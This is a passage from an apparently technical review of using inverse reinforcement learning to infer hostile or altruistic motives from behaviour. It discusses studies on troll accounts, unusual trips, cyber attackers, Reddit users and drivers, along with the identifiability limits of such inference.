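Luceri and colleagues started with 1,148 accounts from the US Congress's list of Russian trolls and 1,166,760 other accounts that had tweeted about the 2016 election. They kept only accounts with at least ten posts of their own and involvement in at least ten posts by others, which left 342 trolls and 1,981 other accounts.

Maximum-entropy inference estimated 12 rewards for each account, one for each pair of feedback and action, from counts of how often each response followed each action. For example, one reward describes how much an account seemed to value posting something new just after a repost. The classifier had no access to the text of the posts, and it couldn't detect coordination between trolls because it processed one account at a time.

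The researchers tried two versions of reward inference with eight kinds of classifier. The best combination used AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules into one classifier, and reached an AUC of 89.1%. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen troll a higher score than a randomly chosen other account, so guessing would get 50%. The other 15 combinations scored between 74.1% and 86.7%. The 89.1% is probably slightly too high, because the best of the 16 was chosen using the same accounts.

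The classifier correctly identified 79.5% of the trolls and 83.2% of the other accounts. Its accuracy improved when the researchers required more activity from each account.

The rewards that helped most in detecting trolls were those for what an account did after other users had reposted or replied to it. Trolls posted regardless of feedback and seemed to value being reposted less than ordinary users did. This describes an account that broadcasts, but the 12 numbers don't measure what it broadcasts or how that affects the people who read it.

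One of the 12 rewards is also not based on any observed behaviour. The data include only moments when an account did something or someone responded to it, so they never show an account staying silent after getting no response, but the method still produced a reward for that combination. This reward was almost the same for every account, and the classifier gave it little weight, but someone reading the table of rewards might mistake it for a finding about the account.

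### How many flags would be right?

The share of flags that are right depends on how common trolls are:

share of flags that are right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of accounts that are trolls, t is the share of trolls that the classifier flags (0.795), and f is the share of other accounts that it flags (0.168). The table uses the study's values of t and f to calculate results for three groups of accounts. The researchers don't report these results.

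| Group | Trolls | Others | Trolls flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 1,000 | 1,000 | 795 | 168 | 83% |
| Filtered sample | 342 | 1,981 | 272 | 333 | 45% |
| Original collection | 1,148 | 1,166,760 | 913 | 196,016 | 0.46% |

Luceri and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on roughly equal numbers of trolls and other accounts, so their test resembled the top row. A platform searching through everyone who tweeted about the election would be closer to the bottom row, where more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong. That row is calculated as if the classifier did equally well on accounts with very few posts, which give it less data, so the true share of wrong flags is probably even higher.

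The classifier flags 16.8% of ordinary accounts, so it is hard to accept the researchers' description of it as conservative and their claim that it mainly minimises false accusations. For half of its flags in the original collection to be right, it could flag only about 1 in 1,280 ordinary accounts while catching the same share of trolls.

A flag still raises the odds that an account is a troll by a factor of about 4.7 (0.795 / 0.168). That could help a moderator decide which accounts to read first, but it wouldn't justify suspending anyone.

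### Unusual journeys

Oh and Iyengar tested their anomaly detector, which compares new behaviour with a usual pattern, on two sets of real journeys. One contained GPS records from 182 people over three years. They chose ten people with many recorded trips and inferred a separate reward function for each from the person's location, speed and direction, and from where and how long ago the trip had started.

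The detector flags a journey when its inferred reward is more than two standard deviations below the person's average. To estimate the detector's uncertainty, the researchers trained ten versions of each reward function on different random samples of the trips. A stricter form of the detector flags a journey only if the ten versions roughly agree.

Neither set of journeys came with labelled anomalies, so Oh and Iyengar mixed other people's trips into each person's test data and labelled a few odd detours by hand. When anomalies made up 10% of the test data, the stricter detector found 84% of them, and 35% of its flags were right. When anomalies made up 5%, it found 81%, but only 18% of its flags were right. The share of correct flags halved mainly because there were fewer anomalies to find and more ordinary trips to flag by mistake. This is the base-rate problem from the troll calculation,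 measured on real trips. These figures imply that the detector flagged roughly 17% to 20% of ordinary trips, about the same as the troll classifier's rate for ordinary accounts.

The other set contained more than a million trips by 442 taxi drivers in Porto. The researchers inferred one reward function for all the drivers and defined an anomaly as a trip of more than 50 minutes. They cut off the ends of these long trips so that the detector couldn't identify them by length alone. The basic detector found 57% of the long trips, and 92% of the trips it flagged were long.

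A flag on a taxi trip therefore means that the trip looks like the start of a long drive across town. A flag on a GPS trip means that the trip is unusual for that person, as a visit to a friend in hospital would be. Such a detector could help reveal that somebody else has taken a person's phone or car, but someone would still have to find out why the trip was unusual.

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make flags a better indicator of danger. Their method, TRAP, is designed to flag driving that is likely to end in a crash or with the car off the road. They tested it only in a driving simulator.

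To infer the rewards, the researchers took a competent driving program and added increasing amounts of random noise to its decisions. They assumed that more noise means worse driving, and fitted a reward function that gives less noisy trips higher total rewards. They then took trips that had ended in a crash or off the road, cut them short at random points, and trained a small language model to predict the bad ending from the car's sensor readings, its actions and the inferred rewards up to that point. Because the endings were missing, the model had to learn the early signs of trouble.

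The test used more than 14,000 simulated trips. A set of rules labelled a trip anomalous if it included zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, driving between lanes or tailgating. TRAP found 90% of the anomalous trips, and 75% of the trips it flagged were anomalous. Its AUC was 0.90 and its overall accuracy was 83%. These results imply that about 44% of the test trips were anomalous. If only 1% of trips on a real road were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of the flagged trips would be anomalous.

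TRAP's flags are more closely tied to harm than a flag for an unusual taxi trip, but they concern harmful outcomes, not the driver's intent. A driver who has fallen asleep may drift towards another car just as a driver who wants to hit it would, and the method has no way to distinguish the two.

### Attackers in computer logs

Investigators of a computer attack usually know that the behaviour was hostile and want to know more about who was responsible. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) inferred attackers' preferences from logs of six attacks. The attackers were red teams (groups that attack a system to test its defences) in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

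The logs record events such as one program opening a file or contacting a server, and the largest attack involved more than 469,000 of them. The researchers linked events that had led to one another and matched the resulting patterns to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This reduced each attack to between 7 and 55 actions, such as getting into the computer, downloading a tool or deleting evidence. They then inferred how much weight each attacker put on six things:

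- discoverability (leaving traces)
- attributability (doing things that help identify the attacker)
- sophistication
- impact
- evasion
- duration

Nobody had asked the attackers what they preferred, so Shinde and Doshi checked the weights indirectly. Two inference methods ranked the six preferences similarly, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.94, although the lowest wasn't statistically significant. The weights also broadly matched Shinde and Doshi's own description of each attack.

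The second check is weaker than it looks, because each preference is defined by particular actions. Evasion means deleting evidence, and the description of an attack mentions evasion if the attacker deleted evidence. An attacker who deletes a file will therefore tend to have both a high inferred preference for evasion and a description that mentions it, whatever the reason for deleting the file.

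The names of the preferences can also mislead. The model counts contacting a server the attacker controls as a sign of attributability, because investigators may be able to trace the server. All six attackers contacted such a server, so all six appear to have valued attributability. They presumably did it to control the attack, and being traceable was a side effect they would have preferred to avoid.

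Failure causes a similar problem. One attacker never gained higher privileges or deleted the downloaded tool, and the method inferred negative weights for impact and evasion. The attacker may not have cared about either goal, or may have lacked the time or skill to achieve them.

The method starts from an attack that investigators have already found, so it doesn't detect attackers. Shinde and Doshi suggest using the weights as a signature to link an attack to a known group, since a group's preferences should last longer than its tools. They don't test this idea, and a test would need several attacks from each of several groups. In their results, one attack on a FreeBSD computer and another on a Linux computer produced the same four stronger and two weaker preferences. Either the attackers were alike, or six broad preferences aren't enough to tell attackers apart.

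### Disagreement on Reddit

*Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu, 2025) studied 662 Reddit users over six years, using 5.9 million interactions, to find out whether people who behave alike also talk about the same things. The study wasn't meant to build a detector, but one of the groups it found looks, at first, like one a detector should flag.

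The researchers chose about 45 users from each of 15 communities on subjects including football, video games and politics. A language model labelled each reply as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. The reward model had 12 situations, such as having just received a disagreeing reply, and six actions, such as starting a thread, waiting or posting a disagreeing reply. They inferred each user's rewards, calculated the policy these rewards implied, and sorted the users into five groups with similar policies.

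Yuan and colleagues call one group of 124 users "Disagreers". These users often posted disagreeing replies, especially after somebody had disagreed with them, and rarely waited for an answer. The researchers write that the group's purpose "seems to be to disagree with others". Disagreers were more common in communities about news and politics.

The Disagreers aren't necessarily the harmful users, however. Only 5 of the 45 users from r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump community that Reddit later banned for breaking its rules, were Disagreers. The researchers read 100 comments from the community and found much of the content abusive or hateful, but its members mostly agreed with one another and directed their abuse at particular people. A detector that flagged Disagreers would clear 40 of these 45 users and flag many people who argue about the news.

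This happens because the model records whether a reply agrees with the comment above it, but not how it affects anyone else. Two users who agree with each other while insulting a third person therefore look friendly. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model doesn't include the person being insulted.

The Disagreers' behaviour also seemed to vary more from year to year than that of some other groups, so a single reward function for all six years may represent a temporary dispute as a lasting preference for disagreement.

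### How much drivers care about others

Research on drivers comes closer to the altruism level. It uses social value orientation, which questionnaires also measure, and expresses it as an angle φ. A driver acts on

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward

A driver is selfish at φ = 0°, weighs both drivers' rewards equally at 45°, and values the other driver's loss as much as their own gain at −45°. For angles between −90° and 90°, the altruism level λ is tan φ, so φ = −20° gives λ = −0.36.

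Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built this into a program for self-driving cars. The program estimates a human driver's angle from how their car moves, predicts what the driver will do next, and plans the self-driving car's route accordingly. It models the drivers as players in a game, each responding to the other. The researchers applied it to highway merges and to left turns across oncoming traffic, and report that including the angle reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%. According to a repost of their summary, *social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), the test covered 92 merges by human drivers.

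These estimates come from ordinary driving. In TU Delft's *Predicting people's driving personality*, co-author Alyssa Pierson says that estimating social value orientation outside the laboratory will matter well beyond self-driving cars. This would be an advance for detection, because a hostile person has good reason not to answer a questionnaire honestly.

However, the 25% measures how well the program predicts where a car will go, and nobody knows the drivers' true attitudes. A driver who leaves a gap may be considerate, slow to react or looking at a phone. The program may attribute all three to the angle and still predict the next few seconds well. Researchers could check this by giving the same drivers a questionnaire and comparing their answers with the inferred angles.

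*A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) estimates the angle with maximum-entropy inference and keeps updating it from a moving window of recent driving. The updates can capture changes that a fixed altruism level would miss, such as a driver becoming less patient in a queue. But a short window contains little evidence, so the estimate is likely to be noisier.

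*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) includes altruistic, prosocial and competitive drivers. It assumes a competitive driver competes on all three objectives in the reward model, which wouldn't fit someone who competes for position but is careful to avoid a crash. *SocialTraj* (2025) also uses maximum-entropy inference, and allows a driver's social value orientation to be any angle in the full circle, so it can represent drivers who want others to lose.

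To turn any of these methods into a detector, researchers would need a set of drivers known to be hostile, so that they could measure how many the method catches and how many hurried drivers it wrongly flags. Traffic has one advantage over a kitchen with two cooks, which is that each driver meets many others with different amounts to lose. Researchers need this variation to tell hostility from self-interest. But most encounters last only a few seconds, and an observer can't easily tell how much such a short delay matters to somebody.

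### Do inferred rewards beat behaviour alone?

Inferring rewards takes more computation and more assumptions than comparing behaviour directly, so it should give better results. Three studies compared the two approaches, and the table shows the best score for each. F1 combines the share of anomalies found and the share of flags that are correct into one number between 0 and 1.

| Test | Measure | With inferred rewards | Best method without them |
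|---|---|---|---|
| Personal GPS trips, 10% anomalies (Oh and Iyengar) | F1 | 0.495 | 0.312 |
| Taxi trips (Oh and Iyengar) | F1 | 0.702 | 0.678 |
| Simulated driving (Bastola and colleagues) | F1 | 0.822 | 0.688 |
| Simulated combat | Accuracy | 72% | 61% |

In Oh and Iyengar's tests, the strongest alternative to the reward-based detector was a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal trips and flags any trip it reconstructs badly. The reward-based detector was clearly better on personal trips but only slightly better on taxi trips, where its stricter form scored 0.680, almost the same as the neural network.

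In the simulated driving test, the strongest alternative to TRAP was an isolation forest, a standard method that flags data points that are easy to separate from the rest. TRAP's advantage over it may not come from the rewards, because TRAP also uses a pretrained language model and learns from trips that ended badly. TRAP scored slightly lower than the isolation forest under moderate noise imitating fog or dust (0.814 versus 0.834), but much higher under heavy noise of the same kind (0.803 versus 0.617).

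The combat result comes from the study with the fairest comparison, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021). The researchers simulated 36 matches between two teams of computer-controlled soldiers. One team always charged, while the other charged in 12 matches, tried to go round the side in 13 and retreated in 11. The researchers summarised the second team's behaviour in each match by the distances and angles between soldiers, then inferred a reward function from that summary. They trained the same kind of classifier on the summaries and on the rewards, and tested it by leaving out one match at a time and having it predict the second team's strategy in that match.

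The classifier identified the strategy in 26 of the 36 matches using the rewards and in 22 using the summaries. Always guessing the most common strategy would have been right in 13. The difference of four matches could be luck, and the summaries did better at recognising the matches in which the team went round the side.

The researchers calculated the rewards from the summaries, but the rewards can do better than the summaries because they also draw on a simple simulation of what else a soldier could have done in each match. We learn more about a soldier who moves away from the enemy when they could have attacked than about one who had nowhere else to go. If the simulation is wrong, the advantage may disappear.

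The troll study doesn't settle the question, because the behaviour-only method it used for comparison had less information and no labels. Luceri and colleagues mention two other detectors of Russian trolls developed at about the same time. One uses 49 linguistic signs of deception, and the other combines language, account details and activity counts. The study didn't test its classifier against either, so we can't tell whether inferring rewards would help a platform that can read the posts.

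### New offenders and new platforms

Luceri and colleagues tested their classifier on accounts that weren't in its training data, but those accounts came from the same Russian operation and the same election. The 89.1% therefore measures how well it recognises more accounts from an operation that investigators have already uncovered. They expect the approach to work for other countries' trolls and on other platforms because it doesn't depend on language or account details. That is plausible for the method, but the trained classifier may have learned habits particular to one office in Russia. They also cite earlier research which found that state-sponsored trolls change their behaviour over time, and trolls who try to avoid detection may change it further.

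A proper test of whether a classifier trained on the 2016 trolls would recognise new ones needs a new set of confirmed trolls and a matching set of ordinary accounts from the same country that discuss the same subjects. Luceri and colleagues say such data is hard to get because the data Twitter had released on other operations covered only the malicious accounts. Yuan and colleagues mention later research that used a similar framework to study propaganda after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but applying the framework to a new campaign doesn't show whether the original classifier would work on it.

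Bastola and colleagues rebuilt Oh and Iyengar's detector and tested it in a new setting, their own simulated trips. It classified only 27% correctly, so reversing every verdict would have got 73% right. It did well on sudden braking but failed on nearly everything else, even after the researchers searched for the best threshold. The test wasn't entirely fair to the original detector, because it used a competitor's reconstruction and replaced GPS positions with distance sensors. Still, the result shows that a low inferred reward can be a sign of an anomaly in one setting and of normal behaviour in another.

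TRAP handled kinds of bad driving that were missing from its training data better. In four tests, the researchers removed two or three of the five kinds from the training trips, and TRAP's F1 was between 0.73 and 0.87. But the isolation forest, which doesn't infer rewards, scored within 0.04 of TRAP in all four tests and beat it in one. All the trips took place in the same simulator.

The combat matches show that circumstances can affect the inferred rewards. When Rucker and colleagues grouped the 36 inferred reward functions by similarity, seven matches formed their own group. These matches included all three of the team's strategies, but the two sides had started very close together in each one. Many soldiers died before either side could carry out a plan, so the inferred rewards reflected the starting positions more than what the team was trying to do.

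## Why can observed behaviour alone mislead?

An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants, what it believes, which options it has and how reliably it picks the better one, but an observer sees only the resulting actions. Agents with opposite motives can therefore act in exactly the same way, and more observations of the same kind often won't distinguish them.

### Rewards that fit equally well

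The feasible reward set contains all the reward functions that explain the observed behaviour equally well. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, describe it for a single agent that always takes the best action, using a result that Metelli and colleagues published in 2021. Every reward function in the set has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × E[V(s′)] − G(s, a)

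V(s) can be any number for each situation s, and E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the situations that may follow. G(s, a) is how far action a falls short of the best one. It is zero for actions the agent takes, and can be zero or any positive number for actions it never takes.

The set always includes the constant reward functions, for which V is the same in every situation and G is zero everywhere.

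The terms in V are potential shaping, which adds rewards and penalties that cancel out over time. They can make a harmless agent look hostile. Suppose a selfish cook gets an extra reward when her colleague starts waiting for the pot and loses it when he stops. Her behaviour doesn't change, but someone who looked up her reward for making him wait would find a positive number. If shaping added a penalty there instead, she would look considerate.

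An observer can avoid this mistake by comparing whole courses of action instead of single entries in the table. Shaping changes the total reward of every course of action from the same starting situation by the same amount, so blocking the pot keeps the same advantage in total reward over leaving it free.

G is harder to pin down. If a cook never tampers with her colleague's dish, the observer can't tell whether she is slightly reluctant to do it or horrified by the idea. Poiani and colleagues show that observing less skilled agents with the same aims can help. In their two-situation example, an expert always takes one action and a trainee always takes another. If the observer knows that the trainee does at most ξ worse overall, the trainee's action can't be more than ξ worse than the expert's. Observing the trainee adds no information if she behaves like the expert or if ξ is very large.

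This approach might work for studying a troll farm, where staff of differing skill presumably work towards the same goals. But the observer would need to know how well each staff member performs by the farm's own standards, and outsiders rarely know that.

### Interacting agents leave more room

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the feasible reward set for agents playing a Nash equilibrium. If each agent always takes the same action in a given situation, the formula above still applies, with a now listing every agent's action. G is zero when every agent acts as recorded, and zero or more when only agent i deviates. When another agent deviates, G can be any number, positive or negative. The formula printed in the paper leaves out this last possibility, but the paper's main example depends on it.

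In that example, two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. Each gets 3 if both choose the stag, 1 if both choose the hare, and nothing if they choose differently. If the record shows both always choosing the stag, the observer learns only that each hunter prefers the stag when the other chooses it.

Freihaut and Ramponi give two very different games that fit the same observed behaviour. In the first, hunting the stag is each hunter's better choice whatever the other does. In the second, a hunter gets 2 whether he joins the other or deserts him, but the deserted hunter gets −1. A hunter who hunts the stag in the second game passes up a chance to hurt his partner at no loss to himself, so an observer who inferred that game would think him kind. In the original game, he is only looking after himself.

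The observer also learns little about how the hunters feel about each other. In the original game, if a hunter has an altruism level of λ, catching the stag together is worth 3 + 3λ to him and deserting his partner is worth 0, so he chooses the stag at any λ above −1. A devoted friend and a man with λ = −0.5, who would give up almost half a point to make his partner lose a whole one, both choose the stag, and the observer sees the same behaviour from each.

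Occasional deviations help an observer tell the games apart. Freihaut and Ramponi also suppose that the hunters follow the softmax choice rule. One has β = 0.5 and chooses the stag 78% of the time, and the other has β = 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. An observer who knows both values of β, and assumes that the hunters have the same payoffs, can use these percentages to write two equations and solve them for the hunters' gains. A hunter gains about 3 from choosing the stag when the other does, and about 1 from choosing the hare when the other does. These gains rule out both alternative games.

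The observer still can't tell what a hunter loses when his partner deserts him. Suppose we add 3 to both of his payoffs for the case where the partner chooses the hare. This doesn't change how his own two actions compare, so he behaves the same way. But when his partner deserts him, a hunter who chose the stag loses 3 under the original payoffs and nothing under the new ones. An observer needs to know this loss to judge whether one agent harmed another, and the victim's choices in a single encounter don't reveal it. Over a longer interaction, the victim may reveal it by avoiding situations in which his partner tends to desert him.

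Agents who are still learning reveal more than agents who have settled into an equilibrium. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, try to reconstruct a hidden incentive rule, such as a road toll or a subsidy, from the actions of people subject to it. Different rules can produce the same equilibrium, so they use the period before the agents reach one. In their model, an agent keeps a score for each action and updates it after every round:

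new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × what the action would have earned against the others' latest actions

Here α sets how quickly the agent learns. The agent then chooses by applying the softmax rule to the scores. In Chicken, a record of drivers who are still learning would include rounds in which the bold driver swerved, so the observer could see how the other driver responded.

An and Du report that, in simulations with up to about a hundred participants, their method reliably recovered the payoff differences that could be determined from behaviour. The observer has to know roughly how the agents learn, which is a strong assumption when the agents are people. The method also attributes the payoffs to the incentive rule rather than to the agents' own tastes. This suits cases like the cook who sabotages her colleague to earn a bonus.

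### When a competitive game has only one answer

In some games, the record does determine the rewards. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* gives exact conditions for two-player zero-sum games in which both players follow the softmax choice rule and the observer knows β. The payoff for each pair of actions is a weighted sum of d features, and the observer has to find the weights θ. If one player has m actions and the other has n, comparing how often they take each action with how often they take a reference action gives m + n − 2 equations, which we can write as

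M × θ = c

M contains the average differences in features between actions, and c contains the logarithms of the frequency ratios, divided by β. The weights are unique if and only if the rank of M is d, the number of weights. That rank is at most m + n − 2, so the observer can recover at most that many weights. If each agent has ten actions, the observer can recover at most 18 weights to describe 100 pairs of actions.

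Matching pennies shows how the condition can fail. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins θ from the second if the coins match and pays him θ if they don't. Both show heads half the time whatever θ is, so M is all zeros and has rank 0, although there is one weight to find. An observer can't tell how large the stakes are, or even which player wants the coins to match. If the first player also gets a bonus for showing heads, whatever the other does, the players stop choosing evenly, and the two equations then determine both the stakes and the bonus.

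In a Markov game, the observer combines the equations from every situation. The observer can determine the rewards at a given step uniquely only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one, because the value of an action includes later rewards.

These conditions are seriously limited for detecting hostility because they assume a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The observer has therefore assumed that the players are opposed before looking at the record. The conditions help to determine what the players are fighting over and how much it matters to them. For agents whose interests may partly coincide, the two-group theorem of Villin and Dimitrakakis is more useful because it does not assume any particular level of altruism.

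### A hostile cook or a perverse altruist?

All these results assume that agents tend to pick the actions they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by its reward function and its planner, the rule that turns the reward function into a policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the rewards were. An observer who sees only the policy and knows nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function.

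In the blocking example, the log-odds of blocking a partner are β × (x − λh), where x is the cook's gain and h is the partner's loss. The hostile cook and a very different one have the same log-odds with both partners:

| Explanation | β | x | λ | Partner loses 1 | Partner loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and consistent | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Altruistic and perverse | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

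The perverse altruist loses 1 by blocking and cares about her partner's loss as much as her own, but she tends to pick whichever action she likes less. Watching her with a second group of colleagues can rule out potential shaping, but it won't reveal this tendency, because reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged in every group.

When several explanations fit equally well, people often pick the simplest, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For example, the cook may want nothing and just behave as she does, or she may want, at every moment, exactly what she is doing. The perverse altruist is also about as simple as the hostile cook, because adding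 two minus signs turns one into the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to explain such differences. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but they prove the result about reversed signs, assuming a programming language that can express the reversal briefly.

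They reply that the observer has to add what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice. Observation alone can't supply these. People already seem to share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) use assumptions of this kind to infer rewards and rationality together in zero-sum games. Because strong preferences and consistent choices can look alike, the paper fixes the overall size of the reward weights. The weights and β are then unique if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often.

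They tested this on random games with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observations, where the true β was 0.5. Their method missed the true weights by 0.12 on average, and a method that was given the true β missed them by 0.14. When the second method was given β = 1 instead, its error was 0.50, and with β = 0.25 it was 1.04. The true weight vector had length 1, so these last two errors are about what we would expect if the estimated weights had the right proportions but were half and twice the right length, respectively.

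A wrong but positive β is therefore a fairly mild problem for detection, since it doesn't change the sign of λ in the blocking example. But the sign does depend on β being positive, which Virk and colleagues assume. Without that assumption, a negative β and reversed weights of the same overall size would satisfy their equations just as well.

A cook who avoids burns may still have a negative β, because she could love burns and reliably choose what she likes less. To rule out this perverse reading, the observer has to bring in something from outside the record, such as the fact that people dislike being burned. Given that fact, her care around hot pans shows that β is positive. In the blocking example, knowing that she gains from using the pot would be enough, because the perverse reading requires x to be −1.

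So if we can safely assume one thing about what an agent wants, we know the sign of β for every decision it makes in the same way. That seems a sound basis for judging most agents, but a weaker one for an agent that chooses well in most matters and badly in one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that failing to achieve an achievable goal doesn't show that somebody wanted to fail. A cook can be excellent with food and hopeless at helping people, most likely because she is wrong about what helps them.

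### Helpers with false beliefs

Suppose a cook believes that the pot is overheating and will ruin any dish her colleague puts in it. In fact the pot is fine, and he loses his dish because he can't use it. She blocks him for his own good. If she believes that blocking saves him b, her log-odds of blocking are

β × (x + λ × b)

Suppose β = 1, x = 1 and λ = 1, so the cook cares about her partner as much as about herself. If she thinks she is saving one partner 1 and another 3, when they actually lose those amounts, her log-odds are 2 and 4, the same as the hostile cook's. Unlike the perverse altruist, she reliably picks what she thinks is best and gains from using the pot, so the assumptions that ruled out the perverse reading don't rule her out.

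The observer can infer only the product of the cook's altruism level, λ, and the effect she believes she is having on her colleague. An observer who gets the sign of that belief wrong will also get the sign of λ wrong. A false belief on the cook's part can also hide hostility. If a cook with λ = −1 hasn't noticed that anyone is waiting, she believes that blocking affects nobody, so she behaves like a selfish cook.

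The best evidence is what the agent does after learning the truth. If the mistaken helper learns that the pot works, her log-odds of blocking the partner who loses 3 become 1 − 3 = −2, and she blocks him 12% of the time. The hostile cook still blocks him 98% of the time. Sometimes the record includes such a moment, such as a shift on which the colleague complained, but the observer must still check that the cook heard and believed the complaint.

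### A wrong model of how the agent chooses

An observer who knows an agent's beliefs can still infer the wrong rewards if the observer's model of how the agent chooses is wrong. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine this problem, called misspecification, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

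In the blocking example, the observer assumes that β is the same with both partners. Suppose the partner who loses 3 works only on busy nights, when the cook concentrates harder. If the cook is selfish, with x = 2 and λ = 0, her log-odds of blocking are 2 on quiet nights, when β = 1, and 4 on busy nights, when β = 2. The observer would wrongly conclude that λ = −1 and that she is hostile. If busy nights tire the cook instead, a hostile cook can look selfish, because a β of 0.5 on those nights lowers her log-odds from 4 to 2.

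Choices that affect nobody else can help here. If the cook also chooses her knife more consistently on busy nights, β has probably changed, and the observer can estimate it separately for each kind of night.

The observer may also be wrong about which options the agent had, a problem that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) addresses. Suppose the kitchen is busy on five nights out of six, and on those nights dirty dishes cover the counter, so the cook has to use the pot. A selfish cook who blocks the second partner 88% of the time when she has a choice will block him about 98% of the time overall. An observer who doesn't know about the dishes would infer a λ of about −0.95. Watching more nights would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

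Many researchers respond by building specific biases into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that infers short-sighted planning, or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, along with the agent's preferences. Other work starts from the softmax choice rule and lets the planner adapt to the agent's systematic errors. Both approaches make the model more realistic, but its flexibility has to be limited, because if the planner could explain any behaviour under any rewards, the behaviour would give no information about the rewards.

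Finally, agents who know that somebody is judging them may behave differently from how they otherwise would.

### When to withhold judgement

These problems suggest that an agent should be flagged only if every plausible reward function in the feasible set is harmful, and that judgement should otherwise be withheld. If even one plausible reward function is harmless, the observed behaviour doesn't justify an accusation.

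The word "plausible" is essential because, if the observer assumes only that the agent takes the best action, the feasible set always includes a constant reward function. That function is harmless, so the rule would never flag anyone. The softmax choice rule excludes constant rewards for any agent that favours some actions over others, and requiring β to be positive excludes the perverse altruist. The observer should state these assumptions, because a verdict of hostility depends on them as much as on the observed behaviour.

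If the standard is the altruism level, the observer only needs to find the highest plausible λ and check whether it is negative, rather than examine every reward function in the set. The record is finite, so the set must also allow for errors in the estimated policies. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* constructs a set that contains every feasible reward function with high probability and shrinks towards the true feasible set as data accumulate. Virk and colleagues do the same for an unknown β, provided the observer can rule out values of β very close to 0.

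The drawback is that many hostile agents go unflagged. Suppose the observer has ruled out false beliefs and changes in β, and flags a cook only if she blocks the second partner more often than the first, by a margin that luck would produce less than 5% of the time. The table shows how many hostile cooks this test would miss, calculated from the softmax choice rule. Both cooks block the first partner 88% of the time.

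| Cook | Missed with 10 chances to block each partner | Missed with 100 chances |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly hostile (λ = −1) | 98% | 14% |
| Mildly hostile (λ = −0.25) | 99% | about 80% |

In return, the rule would flag fewer than 5% of selfish cooks. If the observer has seen a cook with only one partner, who always has the same amount to lose, a selfish explanation always fits, so the rule misses every hostile cook, however long the record is. It also misses every hostile cook if the observer can't rule out the mistaken helper. Each innocent explanation the observer accepts as plausible protects some innocent agents but lets some hostile ones go undetected.

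How strict the rule should be depends on what a flag leads to. If the cook would lose her job, missing many hostile cooks may be better than dismissing one who meant to help but was mistaken. If a flag only means that a manager watches the next shift, the rule is too strict, and a high probability of hostility should be enough. While the observer withholds judgement, the colleague keeps losing his dishes. The owner can still protect him by setting fixed times for using the pot, without having to judge anyone's motives.

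## What can be learned by changing the situation?

An observer who can change an agent's situation can set up the comparison that would reveal its motive, instead of waiting for that comparison to turn up in the record. Suppose the owner of the kitchen charges a cook a fee of f each time she blocks the pot. Her log-odds of blocking become

β × (x − f − λh)

where x is still her gain from blocking and h her partner's loss. Raising the fee by 1 changes the log-odds by −β, and raising the loss by 1 changes them by −βλ. Dividing the second change by the first gives λ, so the owner doesn't need to know β.

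Charging a fee for blocking can separate explanations that fit the same record. When blocking is free, all four cooks in this table block 88% of the time if the partner loses 1 and 98% of the time if the partner loses 3.

| Explanation | Fee of 1, partner loses 1 | Fee of 1, partner loses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 73% | 95% |
| Selfish, but concentrates harder on nights with the second partner | 73% | 88% |
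| Altruistic and perverse | 95% | 99% |
| Mistaken helper | 73% | 95% |

The fee has twice the effect on the selfish cook's log-odds on the nights when she concentrates harder, which shows that β has changed. The perverse altruist blocks more when she has to pay, which identifies her if the owner can assume that she would rather keep her money. The fee doesn't distinguish the hostile cook from the mistaken helper. The owner can only tell them apart by showing the helper that the pot works.

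### When one policy hides the difference

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies an observer who takes part in the game. The observer is the leader in a Stackelberg game, which means that it commits to a policy and the other player, the follower, responds knowing that policy. The follower chooses its response using the softmax choice rule. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward function well enough to choose a good policy, so the researchers measure error as the payoff the leader loses by using the policy that looks best under the inferred rewards instead of the policy that really is best.

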